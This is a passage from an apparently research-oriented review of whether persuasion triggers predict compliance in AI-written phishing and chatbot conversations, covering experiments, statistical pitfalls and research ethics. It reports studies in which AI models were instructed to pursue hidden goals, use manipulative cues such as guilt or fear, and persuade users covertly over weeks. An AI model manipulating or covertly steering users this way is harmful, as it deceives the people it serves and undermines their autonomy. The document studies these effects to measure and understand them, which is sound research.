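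None of these three studies of AI-written phishing separates the effect of the triggers from the effect of personal fit. Butavicius and colleagues' older experiment comes closer, since it used each trigger in both ordinary phishing and spear phishing. Triggers made the ordinary phishing emails look less safe. In the spear phishing emails, which copied the university's real messages, authority worked so well that the students did no better than chance at telling the fraudulent email from the genuine one. This tentatively suggests that authority helps when the rest of the email fits the reader and can backfire when it doesn't, but the experiment had only one email per combination.

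A proper test would use four versions of each email, with and without accurate personal details and with and without a trigger such as authority. Researchers would assign the versions at random and repeat the test for several topics. If authority raised clicks by a similar amount with and without the personal details, a trigger score would be useful even to someone who knew nothing about the recipients. If authority raised clicks only alongside accurate details, the same score would imply different effects on different recipients, and the model would need a term for the combination of trigger and details.

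### When all the emails use the same triggers

A principle that increases clicks can still be of little use for ranking emails if nearly all of them use it. Suppose a deadline raises an email's click rate from 5% to 10%, and 95 out of 100 emails have one. A score based on deadlines gives those 95 emails the same rank, so it can place one email above another in only 475 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or about 10%. If 50 of the emails had a deadline, and it raised clicks by the same amount, the score could do so in 2,500 pairs, or about 51%.

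Language models could easily produce collections like this, because one set of instructions can generate thousands of emails. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the templates for the AI-written emails included established persuasion principles. If a model followed such a template closely, every email would contain much the same appeals, and the successful ones would differ in some other way, such as the choice of personal details. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the model's generic email went to more than 2,000 people, but they all got the same text, so it counts as one email when estimating the triggers' effects.

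There is less evidence that models use the same triggers when they are free to choose. The AI agents in *Belief Cascades* varied their principles considerably from message to message, although they were arguing with one another rather than writing phishing emails. By contrast, none of the answers about religion that Israelsen and colleagues studied used scarcity, so its use didn't vary.

How much the triggers vary will therefore depend on the model, its instructions and the subject. Researchers can measure this variation before sending any emails by coding a few hundred of them. If a principle appears in nearly all of the emails or hardly any, researchers can score its strength instead of its presence, or have the model write some versions with it and some without.

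## Testing the triggers on belief change and decisions in AI conversations

A chatbot can change triggers in response to each reply, for example from a deadline to a favour or from a favour to guilt, whereas a phishing email is fixed once it is sent. This makes it harder to measure each trigger's effect in conversations, because the triggers a chatbot uses depend partly on how the person has been responding.

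The outcomes differ too. A bank customer who gets a phishing email either clicks or doesn't, but someone talking to a chatbot may change an opinion without acting on it, or sign a petition for a cause they already supported. People also usually know they are talking to an AI, so it can't simply pose as their bank. A phishing email's warning about a suspicious login is false, whereas a chatbot arguing for high-speed rail may give true and relevant facts. These facts may be what changes people's minds, but scores for Cialdini's principles leave them out.

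### The Google DeepMind experiments

The most direct test so far is a set of nine experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, or stated a preference between two investment funds or two nutritional supplements. About two thirds then talked for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Everyone then gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. Participants learned only at the end that the researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations asking for donations.

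For some participants, the model's instructions told it to use specific manipulative cues. For others, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses in the first version and 8.8% in the second. These rates come from the policy conversations, so the policy results are the best place to see whether more cues meant more influence. The percentages here are calculated from the published counts:

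| Outcome in the policy experiments | Told to use cues | Given only a goal | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view (began neutral or on the side argued for) | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Changed sides (began on the other side) | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The first version had more than three times the rate of cues, but none of its four results differed significantly from the second version's. Across the policy, finance and health experiments, the version told to use cues did significantly better in three of 12 such comparisons. All three were about beliefs, and it did not do significantly better in any of the six about actions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which a hidden goal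 alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies.

The cues may still have had a modest effect, which the experiments could easily have missed. The version told to use them was ahead in all 12 comparisons, though often by less than one percentage point. If every conversation had five turns and cues fell on them at random, about 84% of conversations in that version would contain a cue, compared with 37% in the other. If a cue made people 5 percentage points more likely to sign the petition, the two versions would then differ by only a little over 2 points. The actual difference was 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.

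The two versions also differed in more than their cues. Only the second had instructions not to invent facts, so false claims may have helped the first persuade people. Appeals to guilt may also leave less space for good arguments. The experiment compares two whole sets of instructions, so a benefit from the cues could have cancelled out a loss from something else.

### Guilt, fear and resistance

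Akbulut and colleagues also compared conversations that contained a particular cue with those that didn't. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as it wanted. When it blamed outsiders, or sowed doubt about the people and institutions around the user, beliefs were more likely to change. (These are the corrected results, published after the team found an error in how it had filtered the data.)

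Giving guilt a negative coefficient in a trigger score built from these results could be a mistake, because the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting.

Suppose guilt has no effect. Half of the participants are open to the model's view, and 60% of them change their minds. The other half are resistant, and 20% of them do. The model uses guilt on 10% of the open people and 40% of the resistant ones. Then 28% of people change their minds in conversations with guilt and 44% in those without it. Guilt seems to lower persuasion by 16 percentage points even though it has no effect. If guilt instead raised everyone's chances by 10 points, it would still look counterproductive, because 38% of people would change their minds with it and 44% without it.

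Conversation length could add to the problem. Someone who keeps objecting may prolong the conversation, which gives the model more turns in which to use guilt at least once.

The positive correlations could be misleading in the same way. If a user is already complaining about politicians, the model may join in, and blaming outsiders would then appear to have persuaded the user. Differences between countries could also produce correlations. People in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 outcome comparisons, so a cue that the model used more often in one country could seem to help or hurt even if it had no effect.

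Chance may also explain some of the correlations. Eight cues and four outcomes would give 32 correlations, and one or two would pass the usual significance test even if no cue had any effect. Akbulut and colleagues limited the analysis to cues with more than 150 observations but didn't correct for the number of tests.

These results also have little bearing on Cialdini's principles, because the paper describes no result for urgency or pressure to conform, the two cues closest to his list. The correlations it describes are therefore no reason to keep or discard the bank model's coefficient for scarcity.

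A better experiment would randomise the cue itself. At the fourth turn, for example, the model could write two versions of its reply with the same arguments, one of which also mentions a deadline. The software would pick one at random. Before that turn, people who got the deadline and people who didn't would be equally resistant on average, so any later difference between them would be due to the deadline or to chance.

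### Information as a rival predictor

Chatbots change people's minds, possibly because of how much information they give. Akbulut and colleagues cite *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a 2025 *Science* paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It found that the factual richness of a model's responses mattered more than personalisation or model size.

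Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well language models and several kinds of human persuader, including elite competitive debaters, changed people's opinions on British policies by text chat. The models moved opinion by about 14 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and the debaters by about 8. The researchers then gave the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them, among other things, what the model would have written in their place. Afterward the debaters moved opinion by just under 10 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

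The models averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

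Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups moved opinion. That is a stronger result than any for trigger scores, but it concerns group averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual participants, so the result doesn't show that counting claims would predict whether a particular person changes their mind.

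Longer messages also have room for more triggers and more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which favours the information account. They also found that words expressing conviction didn't explain the models' lead. Testing Cialdini's principles in the same way would require counting triggers, claims and words in the same conversations and entering all three into one regression.

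The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between 4 and 5. The model limited to human length and speed made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters were doing something else that a count of claims doesn't capture. They may have used triggers, for example, or chosen better arguments.

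A high count of claims also doesn't show that persuasion is honest. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. A chatbot could therefore use none of Cialdini's principles and still persuade people with many invented statistics. That is a good reason for the codebook to record whether evidence is true, as well as whether a message contains any.

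When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A score that predicts people's opinions at the end of a chat may therefore predict little about what they will think later.

### Getting people to act

Phishing tries to get people to act, so experiments that measure actions are a closer match. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form.

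In their second experiment, they randomly assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies and compared them with people who had a neutral chat. Four of the results were:

| What the model's instructions told it to do | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person through a series of small commitments | 20.6 |
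| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. The strategies' effects on opinion and on signing had a correlation of only 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could be much higher, but an earlier experiment with 15 conditions found one of 0.05. A score that predicts belief change may therefore be nearly useless for predicting compliance, and vice versa.

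Of the strategies in these trials, the commitment strategy comes closest to testing one of Cialdini's principles. The model gets the person to agree to a shared value, then state an intention, and then make a pledge, so that signing seems consistent with what they have already said. Consistency words were also associated with more clicks in the bank study. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the strategies at random, so the objection about resistance doesn't apply to their result.

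Still, the commitment strategy beat the facts by only 4.4 percentage points, near the smallest difference detectable with groups of this size. All eight strategies worked, and the best was only 7.5 points ahead of the worst. Even perfect coding of the strategies would therefore explain only a small part of why people signed. Much of the effect may come from something the strategies share, such as a fluent, persistent advocate discussing the petition for several minutes.

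Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, whereas signing increased mainly among those who had. Phishing may be more like signing, because bank customers already want to keep their accounts and the fraudster only has to get them to act. If triggers mostly prompt people to do what they already have some reason to do, an experiment that measures only beliefs will underestimate their effect.

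People's own reports of which techniques worked on them are hard to interpret. In the study with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also had a model and professional fundraisers ask for donations to Save the Children. Measured against a neutral chat, the model raised about three times as much as the fundraisers. Although the model was instructed to use one strategy, explaining what a donation achieves, participants rated it above the fundraisers on all seven techniques in the questionnaire, including commitment and emotion. Someone who has just given money may look back and find everything about the conversation convincing, a problem that coding the text avoids.

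### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these trials, researchers paid people to have a conversation about a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead paid 3,160 American voters to regularly use a general-purpose chatbot for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

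Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. This is strong evidence that a chatbot has trouble persuading people in passing, but weaker evidence that concealment makes persuasion less effective, because the covert group received much less persuasion. Four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

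The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which favoured it. The covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had had a chance to discuss basic income in the last 24 hours, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. In a separate test, a chatbot with similar covert instructions moved opinions about social media by 0.17 standard deviations when the researchers paid participants to discuss that subject.

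However, more exposure didn't reliably change opinions more. In the covert group, the third of people whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Perhaps a few passing remarks are too weak to have much effect, even together.

Trigger scores for messages don't measure how often people will see those messages. If two chatbots use the same words about basic income, but one raises the topic in 3% of conversations and the other in 30%, their messages would get identical scores even though the second chatbot could have far more influence.

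Participants rated the chatbot in the open conversation as far more obviously trying to persuade them than one that made neutral conversation, but it still changed their minds. A person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still find the argument convincing, whereas triggers seemed to backfire in Butavicius and colleagues' ordinary phishing emails.

### Predicting how far beliefs move

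Shen and colleagues tested directly whether software that scans for manipulation can predict belief change. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal that was either harmful or helpful to the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers then scored the conversations with prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.05 with the size of the belief change. One of these eight recorded whether the model had used any of a list of persuasion strategies, so it closely resembles a trigger score. The ninth score, an overall rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14.

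This counts against predicting belief change from the techniques in a text, though it isn't a test of Cialdini's principles. The measure of change also ignores direction, so someone who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's view counts the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it.

Shen and colleagues next asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final belief. The predicted and actual changes in belief had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. These results can't be fairly compared with the detectors' apparently much weaker ones, because these correlations take direction into account and the models also saw the person's starting belief, which can be a good predictor on its own. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points but can fall by 95, and people who give an extreme answer once often give a more moderate one the next time.

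The starting belief could account for a large part of the result. Suppose the ratings before and after are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. A prediction based only on the starting belief, with lower starters expected to rise more, would then have this correlation with the change:

√((1 − 0.7) / 2) ≈ 0.39

The actual correlation between the two ratings may differ, but 0.39 is within the range of the four models. The study's main results include no such baseline, so it's unclear how much the models learned from the conversations. Even the best model's typical error (the root mean square) was large, at 20 points, compared with about 22 from predicting the average change for everyone.

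Adding each person's demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference. The four models are now old, and today's might do better, but they would need to be compared with the same baseline. A trigger score should pass this test too. Researchers could first predict final beliefs from the starting belief, topic and country, then add the triggers and see whether the predictions improve for conversations set aside for testing.

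### Quick requests

Long discussions may be a poor setting for testing the effect of triggers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that distinguishes two routes to persuasion. According to this theory, people weigh a message's arguments when they are motivated and able to think about it, and otherwise rely on simpler cues, such as how credible the source seems.

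If this is right, triggers had less chance to work in the trials of AI persuasion. Participants had agreed to spend time on the subject, and conversations in the study with debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes. Someone clearing an inbox may give a phishing email a few seconds. A chatbot that interrupts a user's work to say that a subscription discount ends tonight is closer to the phishing email than to a policy debate, so the deadline might matter much more there.

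Results from the cards in the Google DeepMind experiments slightly support the triggers. The health cards were presented as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, a plain case of social proof. After seeing them, 46% of the people who had preferred the other supplement switched to the one the cards promoted. Among people who initially opposed the position being promoted, the equivalent figures were 31% for the policy cards, presented as summaries of opinions from search results, and 35% for the finance cards, which contained analysts' views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to participants more. But people may also find it easier to switch supplements than to change their political views, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviews alone.

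The passing remarks about basic income were short arguments about a policy, with no request or deadline. They may therefore not count against the theory, even though users probably gave them little attention and they had little effect.

To test the theory properly, researchers would need to make the same small request in a short message and at the end of a long, factual conversation. In each setting, half of the people would see a deadline. If the deadline increased compliance by 10 percentage points in the short message but by only 1 point after the conversation, results from phishing might carry over to a chatbot's quick requests even though they did not carry over to its arguments. If the two increases were about the same, low attention would not explain why triggers have predicted so little in conversations.

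## Estimating trigger effects from few compliance records

Researchers need records of real compliance to find out whether a deadline or a favour changes what people do, and those records are hard to get. Van der Heijden and Allodi had more than 80,000 reported emails, but only 38 went into their regression. They used those 38 to estimate eight parameters (a constant, a coefficient for each of the six principles, and one for the sender's address), so they had fewer than five emails per parameter.

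### Why the usual standard errors are too small

A Poisson regression assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. If the bank's model predicted 54 clicks for each of many emails, about 95% of those emails should get between 40 and 68. Real counts spread more widely than this because luck isn't the only difference between emails with the same trigger counts. They also have different stories and different numbers of recipients, and some fake sites stay online longer than others. Statisticians call this extra spread overdispersion.

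The residual deviance measures how far the recorded counts are from the model's predictions. In a correct Poisson model with counts of this size, it should be close to the number of emails minus the number of estimated coefficients, here 38 − 8 = 30. The bank's full model has a residual deviance of 814, about 27 times as much. Standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, grow with the square root of that ratio, so the ordinary Poisson standard errors are about five times too small.

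Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use daily case counts to estimate how fast a disease is spreading. Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, simulated outbreaks in which the variance was only 1.5 times the mean. Intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so 82% of the time. By their formula, if the variance were 27 times the mean, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 29% of the time.

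The simplest correction, quasi-Poisson regression, keeps the coefficients and widens the standard errors. Negative binomial regression adds a parameter for the extra variation. Its most common form also gives emails with few clicks more weight relative to those with many, so the coefficients can change too. A third option gives each email its own random adjustment, but *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* warns that this can fit worse than a negative binomial model or bias the estimates, and recommends comparing the two.

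After the correction, the effect of scarcity no longer passes the usual 5% test. Adding scarcity words to the bank's model lowered the deviance from 1,012 to 958, a drop of 54, which is far too large to be chance by the Poisson standard. The correction divides this drop by 27, leaving 2, when about 4 is needed to pass. The drop for consistency shrinks from 254 to about 9 and still passes, although the coefficient for consistency later shrank when the sender's address was added to the model.

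### What the bootstrap found

Van der Heijden and Allodi also bootstrapped the model, refitting it on 5,000 random resamples of the data. A typical resample of the 38 emails repeats some and omits about 14. If a coefficient depends on two or three unusual emails, it will change a lot from one resample to the next.

These are the 95% intervals for the full model, with what each would mean for an email that gained ten more words of that kind:

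| Principle | Coefficient | Bootstrap interval | Ten more words multiply clicks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.00 | 0.45 to 1 |
| Consistency | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 1 to 1.6 |
| Social proof | 0.10 | −0.18 to 0.37 | 0.17 to 40 |
| Authority | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.74 to 1.6 |
| Scarcity | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.74 to 1.6 |
| Liking | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.05 | 0.82 to 1.6 |

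Every interval, even the one for the sender's address (−0.12 to 0.18), includes zero or touches it at two decimal places. The data are therefore compatible with scarcity words raising clicks, lowering them or having no effect. Triggers may still affect clicks, but these emails aren't enough to show it.

The triggers' effects are hard to estimate partly because some triggers tended to appear together. Scarcity and social proof had a correlation of 0.50, and the social proof coefficient fell from 0.11 to 0.04 when scarcity was added to the model, then rose to 0.10 when the address was also added.

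The shorter model that van der Heijden and Allodi preferred has narrower intervals, and its coefficients mostly stayed on one side of zero, but all three of its trigger intervals have 0.00 at one end. The researchers chose its three principles (reciprocity, consistency and scarcity) because they had seen clear trends for them in the same emails, so the intervals are probably too optimistic. A fair test of the three principles would use new emails.

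### Clicks without the number of recipients

The bank didn't know how many people received each email, so its click counts mix persuasiveness with reach. Suppose one fraudster sends an email with a deadline to 20,000 people and 0.3% click, while another sends one without a deadline to 10,000 people and 0.4% click. The first email gets 60 clicks and the second 40. A regression on clicks would attribute a 50% increase to the deadline, even though the email with the deadline was less persuasive.

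For deciding which fake site to take down first, the total number of clicks is what matters, and reach should be part of the prediction. For learning what a deadline does, so that the result can be used elsewhere, researchers need the click rate. If they know the number of recipients, they can get it by adding one term to the model:

log(expected clicks) = log(recipients) + constant + trigger terms

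The trigger terms then describe clicks per recipient.

Van der Heijden and Allodi give several reasons to think that each email reached a roughly similar number of customers. Most customers had reported only one email, which suggests that no group of customers was getting far more than the rest. However, this concerns how many emails each customer got, and a regression on emails depends on how many customers each email reached. They also argue that so few people click on phishing that the number of recipients would have to differ by several orders of magnitude to matter. But expected clicks are proportional to the number of recipients at any click rate, so doubling the recipients should double the clicks.

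Their last argument uses a mathematical model of how emails reach customers, who then report them or click. They reason that if reach were very uneven, the ratio of clicked to reported emails would vary a lot among similar emails, and they find it steady at around 1% to 5%. But in their equations, the chance of an email reaching a customer multiplies both clicks and reports, so a fraudster who doubles the mailing list should double both and leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio should therefore be steady whether or not reach was even.

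The bank did have a rough substitute for the number of recipients: the number of reports. Among the 24 campaigns that lasted more than 100 days, the smallest drew 46 reports and the largest 4,827. Some of that hundredfold range must reflect how easy the emails were to recognise, but the campaigns are unlikely to have all reached similar numbers of people. Adding the number of reports to the regression would have been an imperfect correction, because a convincing email gets fewer reports per recipient, but probably better than none.

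### The emails that never entered the data

An email entered the regression only if a customer reported it, its fake page loaded something from the bank's servers, someone visited that page, and the researchers could match the visit to the email's link. Of the 1,281 distinct emails with suspicious links, 38 (3%) met all these conditions.

Analyzing only emails with at least one click can hide an effect completely. Suppose half of all emails without a deadline get no clicks and the other half get 50 each, for an average of 25. If only 10% of emails with a deadline get no clicks and the rest get 50 each, their average is 45, so the deadline has a large effect. Among emails with at least one click, however, both averages are 50.

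Van der Heijden and Allodi used a stricter filter for their finding that each additional principle was associated with about 13% more clicks, leaving out six emails that each had fewer than ten clicks.

A comparison of emails with and without recorded clicks found no obvious difference in the triggers they used. This is some reassurance that the tracking system didn't favour particular triggers. It can't show that triggers have the same effect on clicks in both groups, since nobody knows how many clicks the emails without records got. Researchers who send their own messages can avoid the problem by choosing the messages in advance and keeping every one in the analysis, including those that nobody acts on.

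### How many recipients a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to tell a click rate of 10% from one of 12%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

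n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 10% compliance rate from a 12% rate would require 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 recipients per message. Distinguishing 10% from 20% would require about 200.

Few phishing experiments are anywhere near large enough to detect a two-point difference. In the 48 papers that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed, the median sample was 248 people, and only three papers used a power calculation to choose the sample size. With 248 people split into two equal groups, an experiment could detect a rise from 10% to about 23%, but not a much smaller one. Only ten of the papers clearly checked that the emails had arrived. If spam filters stopped 30% of them, true rates of 10% and 12% would appear as 7% and 8.4%, and researchers would need about 5,700 recipients per message to detect the difference.

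Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find, as Naqvi and colleagues point out. With 200 people per message at these rates, a difference has to be about 6 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 2 points, any significant result in the right direction will be at least three times the true size. Someone who built a trigger score from published significant results would give most triggers too much weight.

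### Why more recipients can't replace more messages

The 3,800 figure is enough to compare two particular messages, but a claim about deadlines in general needs many different messages. This is because people who receive the same message see the same story and sender, so they tend to respond alike.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. A value of 0.05 sounds small, but at an average click rate of 10% it means that the rates of different messages typically vary by about 7 percentage points around that average. Naqvi and colleagues give the design effect, the factor by which this reduces the useful sample, as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people per message and ICC is the correlation. For 20 messages sent to 200 people each:

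1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95

The 4,000 recipients therefore provide as much information as about 365 independent ones (4,000 / 10.95). Sending each message to a million people would raise this only to 400, because no message can count for more than 1 / 0.05 = 20 independent recipients. Sending 200 messages to 20 people each would still take 4,000 recipients, but they would provide as much information as about 2,050 independent ones.

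Brain-imaging researchers face this limit with the pictures they show people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would object to comparing five highly varied people with five others, yet many compare their stimuli in essentially this way.

The largest phishing datasets also contain few distinct emails. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) covers more than 13,000 simulated emails but only about a dozen templates. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an experiment with over 19,500 employees and ten campaigns. In *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 192,840 deliveries of 17 emails. Nearly all of their urgent emails also used authority, and five of the 17 had the same two cues, financial appeal and curiosity. Ho's and Hydari's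 teams were studying training, for which many employees and few emails can be enough. But anyone who reused Hydari's data to estimate the effect of urgency would have only 17 different emails to compare.

### When nobody complies

A small test may produce no compliance at all. Suppose a chatbot asks 50 people for a password and all of them refuse. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it is π, the chance that all 50 refuse is (1 − π)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

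π = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small medical trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no patient was harmed. For a chatbot with a million users, a rate of 5.8% would mean 58,000 passwords. The "rule of three" approximates the limit by dividing 3 by the number of people, which gives 6% here. To rule out a rate of 1%, about 300 people would have to be tested and all of them refuse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If ten of the 50 people were over 65, the rate for that group could be as high as 26% by the exact formula and 30% by the rule of three.

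The limit applies only to the messages tested and to people like those who took part. If all 50 participants saw the same clumsy request, we can infer little from the result about a better one.

An ordinary regression also fails when nobody complies. If nobody complied with any message that used reciprocity, the best-fitting coefficient for reciprocity would be minus infinity, since no finite number makes the predicted rate exactly zero. Software usually stops at a large negative number with an enormous standard error. Researchers then need either more data or outside information about which effects are plausible.

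### Designs for small samples

When recipients are limited, the best design is to write messages in matched pairs that differ only in the trigger, and to assign the two versions at random. Both versions have the same story, sender and request, so these can't explain a difference in compliance. The difference may still be due to chance, and a trigger such as a deadline may work better in some stories than in others.

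Suppose a deadline raises the click rate from 10% to 12% on average, and its effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Two designs would each have about 80% power:

| People per version | Pairs of messages | Total recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 41 | 32,800 |
| 50 | 108 | 10,800 |

The second design needs a third of the recipients but more than twice as many messages. Writing them used to take the most work, but a language model can now draft 108 pairs quickly. Somebody must still check that each pair differs only in the deadline and that the stories differ substantially between pairs. Matched pairs also make the triggers somewhat artificial, because a fraudster who adds a deadline would probably rewrite the rest of the email to suit it.

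Sending several messages to each person reduces the number of recipients needed, but responding to one message can change how a person responds to the next. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on one simulated phishing email made employees about 4 percentage points more likely to click on the next if the two shared no cues, and 11 points if their cues were identical. Researchers should therefore randomise the order or send each person only one message.

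Multilevel models can handle responses that cluster by message and by person. They estimate how much messages differ, and pull the estimate for a message with few recipients towards the average. The standard errors are more accurate as a result, but the model can't make up for a lack of data. With only ten messages, its estimate of how much messages differ will be poor.

Outside information can enter the estimate through a prior, a statement of which effects are plausible before seeing the data. A good starting point is *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), which combined 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders make, such as whether to tell a story or include humour. The median effect was a correlation of about 0.10 between the choice and persuasion, roughly the difference between click rates of 10% and 17%. For 28 of the 30 choices,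 the range of effects to expect in a new study included both positive and negative values. The range dipped just below zero even for telling people they are free to refuse, one of the more dependable techniques.

A prior based on these results might be centred on 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.14. If a small experiment then found a correlation of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, the combined estimate would be about 0.23. With a standard error of 0.20, it would be about 0.17. But the estimate then depends partly on studies of other subjects. Most of the 30 choices aren't Cialdini's principles, and the outcomes include attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. O'Keefe and Hoeken also suspect that selective publication has inflated the averages. Researchers should report how much the estimate changes under a different prior.

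O'Keefe and Hoeken's review suggests that specifying the context won't improve trigger scores much. When they narrowed the comparisons to particular audiences or kinds of message, the effects became neither much larger nor more consistent. Topic mattered a great deal in the role-play by Raywood-Burke and colleagues, so some contexts may be worth modelling, but each one adds coefficients that a small dataset can't estimate reliably.

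Researchers should test any model on messages that weren't used to fit it. Holding out some of the recipients isn't enough, because a model fitted to other people's responses to a message can predict the rest even if it captures nothing about triggers. With 38 emails, the practical method is to leave out one at a time, fit the model on the other 37 and predict the one left out. Near-copies must be left out together. The result is noisy, since one email with 220 clicks can dominate the average error.

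Ranking is less sensitive to such extremes, and may be all that a response team needs. The 38 emails form 703 pairs, and researchers can count how often the model picks the email with more clicks. A useless score would get half of the pairs right on average, but could get anywhere from 39% to 61% by luck, so 60% would be weak evidence that the bank's model worked. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the top email got slightly more clicks than the second or ten times as many.

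### Ethical limits on collecting real compliance

Larger experiments mean deceiving more people. Detecting a difference between click rates of 10% and 12% takes about 7,700 recipients, about 840 of whom would click. Asking recipients for consent first warns them and probably changes what they do. Sommestad and Karlzén found that only three of the 48 papers described getting informed consent, 18 mentioned approval from an ethics board, and 17 described telling participants afterwards. Some researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them.

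Researchers can compromise, but each compromise makes the data less like a real attack. The German university in Czybik and colleagues' study announced its exercise a week ahead, and Francia and colleagues told participants that the emails were simulated. Researchers can also record clicks without collecting passwords, which protects participants but leaves the more harmful step, submitting a password, unmeasured.

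Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on a simulated phishing email and then seeing a training page raised employees' chance of clicking on the next simulated email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that clicking without consequences emboldened people. The effect nearly vanished when the page framed its lesson around emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious emails, so an experimenter should take as much care over that page as over the phishing email.

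Researchers who run an experiment too small to answer its question still deceive every participant, which is a good reason to do the power calculation first. Testing the most serious requests on real people, such as asking them to hand over their savings, would be unacceptable at any sample size. This makes simulated users tempting, since researchers can test such requests on a model as often as they like.

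## Using simulated users in place of people

A simulated user is usually a language model instructed to play a particular person. This persona may include an age, job, personality and current opinion. The model then reads a message or talks with the persuader, and answers as that person might, for example by rating how likely they are to click a link.

In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025) give the usual reasons for simulating phishing victims. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and can test only a few kinds of attack. Simulated users also can't lose money. Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations alongside their human experiments, and note that in the simulations they could tell the persuading model to behave worse than would have been acceptable with real participants.

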